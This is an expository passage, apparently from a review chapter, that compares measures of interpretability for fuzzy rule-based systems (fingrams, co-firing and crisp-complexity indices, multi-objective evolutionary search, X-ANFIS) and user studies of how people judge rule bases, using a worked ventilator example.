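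People also don't always read rules as strict logic. A sensible reader takes the dyeing expert's rule for short times as an exception to the more general rule, but in step 1 the two rules contradict each other. Logical laws are a reasonable model of some of the conclusions readers draw, but nobody in these studies checked which conclusions real readers drew.

### Fingrams

Pancho and colleagues proposed drawing the interactions between rules instead of describing them in words. Their "fuzzy inference-grams", or fingrams, borrow from maps of science, which link publications that other publications often cite together. In a fingram, each rule is a node, and a link joins two rules that fire together. To calculate the weight of a link, a program runs a dataset through the system and counts how often each rule fires:

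m = (cases in which both rules fire) / √(cases in which rule i fires × cases in which rule j fires)

The weight is 0 if the rules never fire together and 1 if they always do. In the ventilator, if all inputs are equally likely and any strength above zero counts as firing, the rule for HALF fires at almost every input and the rule for high temperature fires at half of them. The link between them has a weight of 0.5/√(1 × 0.5) = 0.71. The rules for low and high temperature have no link because no temperature belongs to both terms.

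A fingram that shows every link is usually too dense to read. This is true even of Pancho and colleagues' system for classifying wines, which has only 24 rules. They remove links with an algorithm called Pathfinder, which keeps the most important ones without cutting any rule off from the others. A second algorithm arranges the nodes so that rules with many connections tend to be near the centre. Larger nodes represent rules that cover more cases, and in classifiers a red link marks two rules that fire together but give different classes.

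A fingram can show relations between rules that are not clear from their wording. Another visualization method places rules near each other if their descriptions are similar, and in the wine example it closely connects two rules that do not fire together for any of the 178 wines. Conversely, rules with different descriptions can fire together, as happened in a system that estimates the length of power line in Spanish villages from the number of inhabitants and the distance from the centre to the edge. Two of its ten rules for villages with very many inhabitants, one for fairly short distances and one for fairly long ones, fired for exactly the same villages but gave different lengths. The fingram shows them as an isolated pair with a link of weight 1. Removing one of them reduced the mean squared error by about 3 per cent.

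That pair covered only about six of the 396 villages in the data, so the gain might not hold elsewhere. A third rule covered no villages, and Pancho and colleagues removed it without changing the error. However, they advise caution with rules at the edge of a fingram because rare cases can be important. For example, a rule for nuclear reactor failures hardly ever fires but is essential when it does.

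### The co-firing index

The co-firing based comprehensibility index, COFCI, turns the links into a score. Pancho and colleagues assume that a system is harder to understand the more its rules fire together. For each pair of rules, the index multiplies the weight of the link by the total number of conditions in the two rules, since long rules take more effort to combine. With P for the number of conditions in a rule, the formula is

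CI = sum over all i and j of (Pᵢ + Pⱼ) × mᵢⱼ

COFCI = 1 − √(CI / MaxThr)

where MaxThr is a threshold that the designer chooses. If CI exceeds the threshold, the index is 0.

CI is about 32 for the five-rule ventilator and about 100 for the nine-rule version. With a threshold of 1,000, the index is 0.82 for the shorter version and 0.68 for the longer one. If the designer sets the threshold at 100, these scores fall to 0.44 and 0. The order stays the same, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

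Pancho and colleagues illustrate the index with the iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers of three species. They used two measurements with three terms each, which gives a full grid of nine rules like the ventilator's. The rule for average sepal length and average width covered 95 per cent of the flowers and fired together with rules for other species in six of its eight links. Merging the nine rules into five left the error at 32 per cent, reduced the average number of firing rules from 3.29 to 2.35, and raised the index from 0.643 to 0.782. (The formula leaves out a rule's link with itself, but the score of 0.643 fits a round threshold of 1,000 only if these links count as 1.)

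Deleting the rule for low length and low width raised the index to 0.818, and the system misclassified one fewer flower. Deleting another rule as well raised the index to 0.860, but the system then made three more mistakes. The index can help identify which rules to examine, but someone still has to check what each one contributes.

The chapter that introduced the index, *Social Network Analysis of Co-fired Fuzzy Rules*, by Alonso, Pancho and colleagues, compares six rule bases for diagnosing breast tumours as benign or malignant. Several are simplified versions of others. The average number of firing rules comes from the training cases, and the accuracy from new ones:

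| Rules | Conditions | Average firing | COFCI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1,755 | 6.04 | 0 | 83.0% |
| 35 | 165 | 2.63 | 0.510 | 94.7% |
| 23 | 155 | 2.98 | 0.675 | 91.8% |
| 9 | 27 | 1.49 | 0.880 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.13 | 0.960 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.969 | 91.8% |

COFCI unsurprisingly ranks the six systems in the same order as the number of rules does, because it is a sum over all pairs of rules and a longer list has more pairs. The average number of firing rules reverses the order of the systems with 23 and 35 rules, so in this comparison it adds information beyond the rule count. It is also closer to the task of someone who wants to understand a single diagnosis and needs only the rules that fired for that patient.

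The choice of threshold is also doubtful. The chapter recommends at least 1,000 times the product of the numbers of classes, inputs and training cases, which would be about 9.2 million here, but the experiment used 10,000. At the recommended minimum, even the system with 195 rules, which Alonso, Pancho and their co-workers describe as not interpretable at all, would score at least 0.73. The recommended threshold also rises with the number of training cases, but the link weights don't, because they are proportions. Doubling the number of cases could therefore improve a system's score even if its rules stayed the same.

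### Average firing and the logical view compared

In *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena (2011) tested whether systems in which few rules fire are also the ones that obey the laws of logic. They ran two sets of experiments, both using an evolutionary program to search for classifiers with low error. One set also minimized the average number of firing rules. The other also minimized the logical view index, which estimates how far a rule base satisfies logical properties. Reducing the average number of firing rules also reduced the logical view index, but reducing the index did not reliably reduce the number of firing rules.

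A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that when only one rule fires for most inputs, the system rarely has to combine rules, so the arithmetic has few opportunities to break a logical law. But a system can also obey the laws when many rules fire. With the vote, the nine-rule ventilator behaves exactly the same after it is reduced to five rules, even though four rules fire for almost every input.

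A designer who can optimise only one of the two indices should probably choose average firing, which is also much easier to calculate. The result doesn't show that doing so makes systems easier to understand. A search for few firing rules may just produce very short rule bases, which pass the logical test easily because they leave little to simplify.

### Converting fuzzy rules into crisp ones

A more recent method measures the interactions between rules by writing out their combined effect as crisp rules. A fuzzy classifier always ends up choosing one class, so its decisions have sharp boundaries that a list of crisp rules can describe exactly. In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) propose the length of this list as a measure of complexity. They also hope the list will help people who are unfamiliar with fuzzy logic.

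The method applies to classifiers that choose the class of the strongest rule. It divides the input space into regions according to which rules fire. If only one rule fires in a region, the region needs one crisp rule. If several fire, it needs one crisp rule for each, with the added condition that the corresponding fuzzy rule is at least as strong as the region's rules for other classes.

In their example, three fuzzy rules assign class 0 if X₁ is LOW, class 1 if X₂ is HIGH and class 2 if X₁ is HIGH. LOW and HIGH don't overlap on X₁, so the rules divide the input space into four regions. One rule fires in two of the regions and two rules fire in the other two, which gives six crisp rules. One of these assigns class 0 if X₁ is below 4.96, X₂ is above 1.19, and X₁ is at least as LOW as X₂ is HIGH. The original three rules are easier to read, but they don't specify which class to assign when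 X₁ is LOW and X₂ is HIGH. The crisp rules do, although a reader still needs the membership functions to apply them in that case.

N fuzzy rules correspond to at most N × 2^(N−1) crisp rules, because every combination of rules might fire together for some input. The maximum is 80 for five rules and 5,120 for ten. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues trained classifiers on five public datasets and found that most stayed below half of the maximum. Systems with the same number of fuzzy rules could differ greatly. Five fuzzy rules became 16 crisp rules for the iris data and 63 for the australian data. Another classifier for the australian data had seven fuzzy rules but only 45 crisp ones.

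The crisp lists were usually longer than those of programs that learn crisp rules directly. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues expected this, since the fuzzy systems were not trained to produce short lists. Among the exceptions was a fuzzy classifier for the australian data, whose three fuzzy rules became four crisp rules. It was right in 86 per cent of test cases, and RIPPER had the same accuracy, also with four rules.

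The regions can have awkward shapes, so the method can also divide them into boxes, each with one interval per variable. This makes the individual rules more familiar but produces far more of them. For a vehicle dataset, ten fuzzy rules became 820 crisp rules, or 340,288 once the regions were divided into boxes. The box list is too long for anyone to read, partly because boxes fit the boundaries poorly.

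Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues also divide the number of crisp rules by the maximum possible, to show how close a system is to the worst case. This ratio is a poor measure for comparing systems with different numbers of fuzzy rules. Ignoring the lines where a membership just reaches zero, the five-rule ventilator has four regions with three firing rules each, so it needs 12 crisp rules. The nine-rule version needs 16. But the maximum rises from 80 to 2,304, so the ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.007, making the nine-rule system look about twenty times less complex.

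## Designing systems to score well on the measures

When an expert writes a short rule base, its length may reflect how simple the problem is or how well the expert understands it. A short rule base mainly shows that the search worked if a program was searching for the shortest one that still predicts well. The program can also change anything its objectives don't measure, and some of those changes can make the rules harder to understand.

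### Two starting points

A designer can start from a readable system and make it more accurate, or start from an accurate one and simplify it. The GM3M experiments used the first approach, starting with evenly spaced fuzzy sets and tuning them.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Concise Fuzzy System Modeling Integrating Soft Subspace Clustering and Sparse Learning*, mostly took the second. Their method learns Takagi-Sugeno rules with a constant in the THEN part. A clustering program groups similar cases, and each group becomes a rule. The program also estimates how much each variable matters to each group, and a rule keeps only the variables above a threshold. The method then chooses the constants p₁, …, p_K to minimise

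½ × (sum of squared errors) + ½λ × (|p₁| + … + |p_K|)

The second term, known as a lasso penalty, tends to push some constants to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues delete the rules whose constant is zero.

Deleting rules whose output is 0 improves the rule count, but it can change the system's answer. In the ventilator with constants, OFF is 0, so both rules for OFF would be deleted. At 5 degrees and 50 per cent humidity, the rule for low temperature has a strength of 0.75 and the rule for HALF has 0.25, so the dial goes to 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. Without the rules for OFF, the weighted average contains only the rule for HALF, and the dial goes to 50. The output stays the same only if the strengths of the deleted rules remain in the denominator, but then rules that nobody can see still affect the answer.

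### An evolutionary search with three goals

Many designers let a program search for systems while optimizing readability and accuracy at the same time. Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007) describe such a search for classifiers in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*. It aims to classify as many training cases correctly as possible, use few rules, and keep the total rule length low.

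The program writes each rule as a string with one symbol per variable. The symbol 0 means the rule ignores the variable, and 14 other symbols stand for fuzzy sets. If 3, 4 and 5 stand for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, the ventilator's rule for low temperature is 30, and the whole rule base is 3043444550. The string leaves out the THEN parts because the program calculates them from the data. For each rule, it adds up the memberships of the training cases in each class and picks the class with the largest share of the total. The rule's weight is that share minus the combined shares of all other classes. To classify a case, the system multiplies each rule's firing strength by its weight and chooses the class of the rule with the highest product.

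The search starts with 200 rule bases of 20 rules each, which the program builds from randomly chosen training cases. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two good rule bases as parents, and usually combine a random selection of rules from each into a new one, with at most 40 rules.
2. Change a few symbols at random.
3. In half of the new rule bases, replace the worst fifth of the rules, partly with rules built from misclassified cases.
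4. After 200 new rule bases, pool them with the old ones and keep the best 200.

The program decides which rule bases are best by checking which ones dominate others. One rule base dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the five-rule and nine-rule versions of the ventilator both get 60 of the caretaker's records wrong, and a three-rule version without humidity gets 150 wrong. The five-rule version dominates the nine-rule one, but neither the five-rule nor the three-rule version dominates the other.

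The program gives rank 1 to the rule bases that no other rule base dominates. It sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that no remaining rule base dominates, and so on. Among rule bases of equal rank, it favors those with few similar competitors, which keeps the selection varied. After 5,000 rounds and a million rule bases, the rule bases that no other dominates are the program's estimate of the Pareto front.

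The trade-off that a search finds between accuracy and interpretability is only an estimate. When Ishibuchi and Nojima ran their search for 20,000 and 50,000 rounds on one dataset, training errors kept falling, but errors on new cases did not always fall.

### Accuracy and size along the front

One of the six datasets has 768 cases for predicting diabetes from eight measurements. Ishibuchi and Nojima trained on about half of them. When the goals were to minimise error and the number of rules, the front contained a single rule with a training error of 31.8 per cent and a pair of rules with 18.4 per cent. Larger rule bases had lower training errors, but on the rest of the data their errors were somewhat higher than the pair's 26.5 per cent, because they had fitted chance patterns in the training cases. In an earlier study, versions of C4.5, a well-known decision-tree program, had errors of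 25.0 to 27.2 per cent, so the two rules were about as accurate.

Adding rule length as a third goal distinguishes between rule bases with the same number of rules. On the resulting Pareto front, the rule bases with two rules ranged from one condition in total, with a training error of 26.9 per cent, to six conditions, with an error of 19.6 per cent.

Ishibuchi and Nojima also combined the goals into a single sum with different weights, which gives one rule base per run. The table shows averages over 100 runs with different splits of the data:

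| Data | Weight of accuracy to size | Rules | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1000 to 1 | 31.5 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| | 10 to 1 | 9.4 | 18.4% | 24.2% |
| | 1 to 10 | 2.1 | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Glass | 1000 to 1 | 28.3 | 17.9% | 37.0% |
| | 10 to 1 | 9.1 | 22.4% | 38.4% |
| | 1 to 10 | 3.0 | 35.2% | 42.9% |
| Heart disease | 1000 to 1 | 28.4 | 26.0% | 46.1% |
| | 10 to 1 | 8.9 | 30.0% | 45.4% |
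| | 1 to 10 | 1.0 | 46.0% | 46.5% |

(The paper describes "size" here as the number of rules, but the 10-to-1 results match those it gives elsewhere for a sum that also includes total rule length.)

Adding rules always improves accuracy on the training data. On new data, it improves accuracy for types of glass but makes little difference for diabetes and almost none for heart disease. A system with only one rule assigns every case to the same class, so the 28 rules for heart disease were barely more accurate than giving every patient the same diagnosis.

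The fronts look better than the weighted sums in one comparison. On the diabetes data, the best rule base on each three-goal front had an average test error of 21.8 per cent, against 24.2 per cent for the corresponding weighted sum. But each front held about 17 rule bases on average, and Ishibuchi and Nojima used the test data to pick the best one, so some of the advantage is luck. They call the advantage potential. For practical use, they recommend setting aside some training data to choose the size, then rerunning the search on all the training data.

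### Penalties and weighted sums

Evolutionary searches are slow because they test so many candidates. Gradient training is much faster. It calculates how the error would change if each number in the system changed slightly, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This works for the centre or width of a fuzzy set, but not for the number of rules, which must be a whole number.

To protect interpretability, a designer can add penalties for violated constraints. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, give the general form, which they trace to Valente de Oliveira's work of 1999:

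total = J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂

J is the error, J₁ and J₂ measure violations of coverage and distinguishability, and K₁ and K₂ are weights. Suppose J₁ is the squared shortfall from a coverage of 0.5. Moving the peak of MEDIUM to 8 degrees reduced coverage to about 0.385, so J₁ is about 0.013. If the move lowers the error by more than 0.013 × K₁, training will still make the move. The penalty therefore discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and the designer has to guess suitable weights before training.

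There may also be no right price. Suppose three versions of the ventilator have these scores, where lower is better:

| Version | Error | Violation | Error + K × violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 + 8K |
| B | 15 | 5 | 15 + 5K |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If K is below 1, A has the lowest total, and if K is above 1, C does. At exactly 1, A and C tie at 18 and B has 20. B never has the lowest total, although a designer might well prefer it as a compromise. It lies above the straight line between A and C, and minimizing a weighted sum can't produce a point above that line.

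### Alternating between two goals

Khaled and colleagues avoid the sum by pursuing the two goals in turn. Their X-ANFIS is a Takagi-Sugeno system with constants in the THEN parts. It extends ANFIS, a widely used method from 1993 for training fuzzy systems with gradients. Each round has three steps:

1. With the fuzzy sets fixed, calculate the constants that fit the data best.
2. With the constants fixed, move the centres and widths of the sets to reduce the error.
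3. With the constants and widths fixed, move the centres so that neighbouring sets get closer to a target distance.

With every variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between two sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths s₁ and s₂ is

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

The target range is 0.4 to 0.5. Training stops when the error on separate validation data no longer improves.

Khaled and colleagues also replaced the usual Gaussian bell curve with a Cauchy curve, 1/(1 + ((x − c)/s)²). When they started ANFIS with very narrow Gaussian sets, training failed completely, but it worked with Cauchy sets of the same width. However, the Cauchy curve has much longer tails, so more rules are likely to fire at once. Three widths from the centre, membership is still 0.1, compared with about 0.01 for the Gaussian.

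They tested the method on nine public regression datasets with 308 to 35,040 cases and 4 to 81 variables, using five rules on each. For comparison, they trained ordinary ANFIS and 500 weighted-sum models per dataset, with weights from 0.01 to 10. The table gives R² and average D for five of the datasets. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

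| Data | ANFIS R² | D | Weighted-sum R² | D | X-ANFIS R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals per day | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
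| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

X-ANFIS reached a D of 0.50 on all nine datasets and usually lost little accuracy, with airfoil noise the clear exception. The experiments don't include an evolutionary search, so they can't show whether X-ANFIS finds systems as good as that slower method would.

The dent in the front can't fully explain why the weighted-sum models did so badly, because a weighted sum with a small enough weight on distinguishability should be nearly as accurate as ANFIS. Even the smallest weight, 0.01, may have been too large. For the power plant, ANFIS had a mean squared error of about 0.003. Its 16 pairs of neighbouring sets fall short of the target by 0.39 on average, so the penalty at that weight would be at least 0.01 × 16 × 0.39², or 0.024. Distinguishability would initially count about eight times as much as the error.

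The measure itself is a bigger problem. If five sets share a scale from 0 to 1, the centres of neighbouring sets can be at most 0.25 apart on average. Five evenly spaced sets of equal width, which many fuzzy researchers would consider very clear, therefore have a D of only 0.25. Neighbouring sets need very different widths to reach 0.50. Two sets 0.25 apart could have widths of 0.10 and 0.53, but then the centre of the narrow set has a membership of 0.82 in the wide one, so the sets are hard to tell apart when measured by possibility. Even two sets with the same centre can have a D of 0.50.

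Khaled and colleagues give their own example of how a model with a good D can have other faults. They trained ten-rule systems on the power plant data and picked a weighted-sum model with the same D as X-ANFIS, about 0.50. In the weighted-sum model, several centres had bunched together and parts of the scale were poorly covered, whereas they describe the X-ANFIS sets as almost evenly spaced. They also found that 50 rules left too little room on the scale to keep the sets distinguishable without losing coverage or meaning.

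### Whether accuracy and interpretability must conflict

Fuzzy researchers have usually assumed that interpretability and accuracy conflict. Gacto and colleagues call them "contradictory requirements", and Ishibuchi and Nojima write that it is impossible to optimise accuracy and simplicity at once. Ojha and colleagues see a similar conflict between rule types, with Mamdani rules easier to interpret and Takagi-Sugeno rules more accurate.

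Every Pareto front shows a trade-off, because the search discards any system that is worse on one goal without being better on another. A front therefore can't settle whether accuracy and interpretability conflict in practice. That depends on how much the extra complexity improves accuracy on new cases. In the evolutionary experiments, going from two or three rules to about 30 reduced the test error by about six percentage points on the glass data but by less than one on the diabetes data.

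Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She argues that when data are structured and the variables are meaningful, complex models such as neural networks often perform no better than simple ones once the data are properly prepared. She also criticises a well-known diagram of the trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because it was not based on data and its axes had no defined scale.

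Rudin's second argument is that real projects don't end with one fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed version of the data. Interpretable results helped the team to find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Once the team had corrected these, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful variables. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

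These claims are compatible with the fuzzy experiments, which held the data and the available fuzzy sets fixed and varied only the size of the rule base. Under these conditions, a larger rule base can nearly always fit the training data better. Rudin asks what an analyst can achieve when understanding the model helps to improve the data. Her examples show that the conflict can disappear, though they come from fields where she chose to look for simple models.

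Recent evidence is mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a method for making neural networks interpretable, which uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the network's internal activations as a combination of a few features. It compares models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, beat single decision trees on all seven datasets, by between 0.015 and 0.19. On one dataset, logistic regression, one of Rudin's examples of a simple model, scored 0.36 against XGBoost's 0.97. XNNTab came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the other. Rudin could object that all the datasets were fixed, but gaps as large as 0.6 are hard to dismiss.

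*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) supports her more clearly. It describes KernelICL, which replaces the last stage of TabICL, a large network for tabular data, with a calculation whose weights people can inspect. On 55 classification datasets, the three versions of KernelICL averaged between 82.8 and 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a version with an ordinary neural network as the last stage and 83.3 per cent for the best version of TabICL. But the calculation starts from 512 numbers that the large network produces for each case, and people can inspect the weights without knowing what those numbers mean. KernelICL therefore loses little accuracy but is much less interpretable than a readable rule base.

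Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. They found that methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train. They didn't rank the methods by interpretability because they saw no consistent, objective way to compare it between different types of model. Rudin made the same complaint about the diagram. Researchers can plot accuracy against the number of rules for one type of system, but they have no agreed measure of interpretability to put on the horizontal axis when they compare different types.

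### Properties outside the goals

The search by Ishibuchi and Nojima limits the number and length of the rules but not the vocabulary. Its 14 fuzzy sets come from four scales with two, three, four and five terms, and every rule can draw on all of them. "Small" on the four-term scale falls to zero a third of the way along, and "small" on the five-term scale a quarter of the way. With triangular sets, the two have a similarity of 0.75 and a possibility of 1. Two rules can use these different versions of "small" for the same variable without changing the number of rules or their total length.

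The goals also leave out rule weights, which can change the result a reader expects. For the ventilator at 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, the strongest rule gives HALF, with a strength of 0.48, and the next gives FULL, with 0.32. If their weights were 0.5 and 0.9, HALF would get 0.24 and FULL 0.29, so the ventilator would run at full power. To predict the setting, a reader would have to multiply each rule's strength by its weight, even though the rules are as short as before.

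A rule base can reach the Pareto front and still not be much use. Ishibuchi's (2007) review of the field, *Multiobjective Genetic Fuzzy Systems*, gives an example of two short rules for the heart disease data. Both rules assign class 1, so the system can never predict any other class.

Ishibuchi warns that searches based on dominance work badly with many goals, so making every desirable property a goal can hinder the search. If two candidates were equally likely to be ahead on each goal, independently of the others, one would dominate the other half of the time with two goals, a quarter of the time with three, and once in 512 comparisons with ten. Nearly every candidate would then have rank 1, and the ranking would barely guide the search.

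Designers can instead turn some properties into limits that every candidate must stay within. Khaled and colleagues describe an evolutionary method by Pulkkinen and Koivisto that limits how far neighbouring sets may overlap and requires the sets to cover the scale to a minimum degree. The search then has fewer goals to balance, although someone still has to choose each limit.

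## Whether the measures agree with people

A search that shortens a rule base makes the system easier to understand only if people find shorter rule bases easier. Researchers can check this by asking people which systems seem clear or, better, by testing what people can do with the rules. Such studies are rare in the fuzzy literature. Silva and colleagues came across a graphical representation that seemed to make fuzzy rules much easier to analyse, but its designers had not yet evaluated it with users.

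### A web poll

Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, used a web poll to evaluate the most common interpretability indices. The answers varied hugely, but a careful comparison revealed some distinct groups of users who judged in similar ways. They concluded that a numerical index alone would never win wide acceptance. In a related paper, Alonso and Magdalena (2009) add that judgements depend on the context and the specific problem as well as on the person, so the same person might judge two applications by different standards.

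Profiles affect how an index should be tested. If people's answers differed only by chance, averaging enough of them would reveal a shared opinion, and a good index would match it. But when people have distinct profiles, the average may not match anyone's opinion. For example, if half of the ventilator's readers prefer five short sentences and the other half prefer the full grid as a table, the two versions tie on average even though every reader has a clear favourite.

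Participants in the poll also felt much more confident ranking systems than giving them numerical scores. Rankings are therefore probably the better data, but they can only confirm an index's order. If readers rank the five-rule ventilator above the nine-rule version, they agree with the order in Nauck's index, but their ranking doesn't show that the shorter version is more than twice as interpretable.

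### An index for each user

The poll's designers proposed an index that adapts to the problem and to the user's own criteria. Alonso and Magdalena developed the idea a year later in *Combining user's preferences and quality criteria into a new index* (2010). Their framework is a hierarchy, with an overall index of quality, covering both accuracy and interpretability, at the top and the fuzzy systems being compared at the bottom. The levels in between divide quality into the aspects that emerged from the poll.

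The calculations come from two older methods. The first, Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, usually obtains weights by asking the user to compare criteria two at a time. If a user considers the number of rules twice as important as total rule length and four times as important as the number of terms, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. People's comparisons often contradict each other slightly, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best.

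The second method is Ronald Yager's ordered weighted average. It attaches weights to positions instead of criteria, so the first weight always goes to a system's best score and the last to its worst:

OWA = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ, where b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₙ are the scores in descending order

This can express how far a user will let a strong point make up for a weak one. In the earlier example, system A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for comprehensibility, and system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If a cautious user gives each system's best score a weight of 0.2 and its worst a weight of 0.8, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.64. With the weights reversed, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.76.

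Alonso and Magdalena report that the index is easy to adapt to give the rankings different users expect. This helps a designer who has one client and many candidate systems, because a program can then rank the candidates. But this adaptability is weak evidence that the index measures interpretability. Suitable weights can put either A or B first, so matching a user's ranking of the two proves very little. A stricter test would set the weights from a user's ranking of one group of systems and then check whether the index predicts how the same user ranks another group.

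The scores also stop being comparable between users. A scores 0.73 if readability counts twice as much as comprehensibility, and 0.57 if the weights are reversed. Someone who found these figures in different papers could easily think they belonged to different systems. Researchers could also choose the weights after seeing the results to favour their own method, unless a rival was better on every criterion. Publishing the weights and the separate scores would solve most of this, but readers would then compare the separate scores, and the adapted index would matter only to the user whose weights it contains.

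### Six cards at a conference

Razak and his co-workers extended Nauck's index to layered systems in 2017, but left open whether people find layers easier than a long list of rules. That year, they asked 25 fuzzy-systems experts at a conference in Naples. *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes the results.

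The participants received six cards, each showing the layout, membership functions and rules of a system for classifying iris flowers from four measurements. The cards formed two sets of three, one with two terms per variable and the other with three. Each set contained a flat system, a parallel one and a serial one (a chain of subsystems), like the seesaw controllers. The participants ranked the systems in each set by interpretability, and separately by how complex they would be to design. A few gave ties.

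The average ranks in the table (1 is best) come from the published counts. The last column gives the extended Nauck index for the cards, assuming that the partitions are strong and that intermediate results have as many terms as the inputs.

| System | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Average rank | Extended Nauck index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, flat | 16 | 5 of 25 | 2.28 | 0.047 |
| Two terms, parallel | 12 | 19 of 25 | 1.32 | 0.292 |
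| Two terms, serial | 12 | 2 of 25 | 2.48 | 0.271 |
| Three terms, flat | 81 | 5 of 25 | 2.40 | 0.005 |
| Three terms, parallel | 27 | 18 of 25 | 1.40 | 0.083 |
| Three terms, serial | 27 | 4 of 25 | 2.24 | 0.083 |

The parallel and serial systems have the same number of rules and conditions, but 76 per cent of the experts ranked the smaller parallel system as most interpretable and only 8 per cent chose the serial one. No count of rules, conditions or terms can explain that difference. Neither can the extended index, which gives the parallel system a slight lead with two terms per variable and none with three.

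The index also greatly overstates the benefit of a serial system. With two terms, the serial system scores almost six times as high as the flat one, but the experts ranked it slightly lower on average. With three terms, it scores 18 times as high, but the experts barely preferred it, even though it replaced 81 rules with 27. With only 25 participants, the small differences between the flat and serial systems could easily be due to chance, but the preference for the parallel systems is much too large for that.

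One possible reason is that a parallel layout can combine the two sepal measurements in one subsystem and the two petal measurements in the other, so each intermediate result describes a recognisable part of the flower. In a chain, the second intermediate result always mixes three measurements and is hard to name.

The experts disagreed much more about design. Twelve ranked the flat system with 16 rules as the least complex to design, twelve ranked it as the most complex, and one put it in the middle. Its average rank is 2, a rank that only one of the 25 experts gave it. Any single score has this problem when people have different profiles. The disagreement may come from two reasonable ways of looking at the task, since a flat system has more rules to write but no intermediate variables to invent.

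The 81-rule system and the two 27-rule systems each received ten first-place rankings for low complexity, and Razak and colleagues describe the three as equally complex. The rest of the rankings don't quite support this, because 13 experts ranked the flat system last and only five ranked the parallel one last.

People who found a system more interpretable also tended to find it less complex to design. The correlation was statistically significant only for the flat systems, where it was 0.42 with two terms and 0.41 with three. For the layered systems it ranged from 0.05 to 0.32. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so perceived design complexity is a poor substitute for perceived interpretability.

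The participants were experts in fuzzy systems who gave opinions without having to use the rules. A caretaker might rank the cards differently, and an expert who likes the parallel layout might still predict its output badly.

A more recent study, *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025), covers a wider range of measures. It introduces FuzzIC, a tool that calculates several complementary criteria from the literature for a given rule base, and tests those criteria in a user study. Some captured characteristics that significantly improved interpretability in practical applications, while others had less influence than expected. If that result holds up, a score that averages all the criteria will partly reflect properties that matter little to readers.

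### Longer rules can be more convincing

Measuring interpretability by total rule length counts every extra condition against a system. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim tested whether people also count extra conditions against a rule. They showed people pairs of rules, such as two rules about the properties of a mushroom, and asked which was more plausible. Participants could choose a strong, weak or no preference and explain their choice. The mushroom data had only ten pairs, so the researchers collected 25 judgements on each.

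On two of the datasets, mushrooms and Quality, rule length had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation with plausibility. A search that minimises total rule length would have moved away from the rules these participants found more plausible.

The preference for longer rules resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. But it isn't necessarily a fallacy, because an extra condition can make a rule right in a larger share of the cases where it applies, even though it can never make the rule apply to more cases. For example, if some hot, dry rooms need less air, "IF T is HIGH AND H is HIGH THEN ventilation is FULL" may well be right more often than the same rule without the humidity condition.

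People can also find a rule plausible without understanding the system better. A reader may find the longer ventilation rule convincing because it gives two reasons for full power. But if humidity makes no difference in hot rooms, the shorter rule would give her a better idea of what the system does, since the longer one might lead her to expect less ventilation in a hot, dry room.

Familiarity with the subject could also affect the result. Allahyari and Lavesson surveyed users about classification models in 2011 and found that they considered decision trees easier to understand than rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention lack of domain knowledge as a suggested explanation for differences in that study. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms, for example, can hardly check whether a condition is relevant and may take a long list of properties as a sign of expertise, while a mycologist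 could recognise that half of the list is redundant.

### Speed, prediction and catching mistakes

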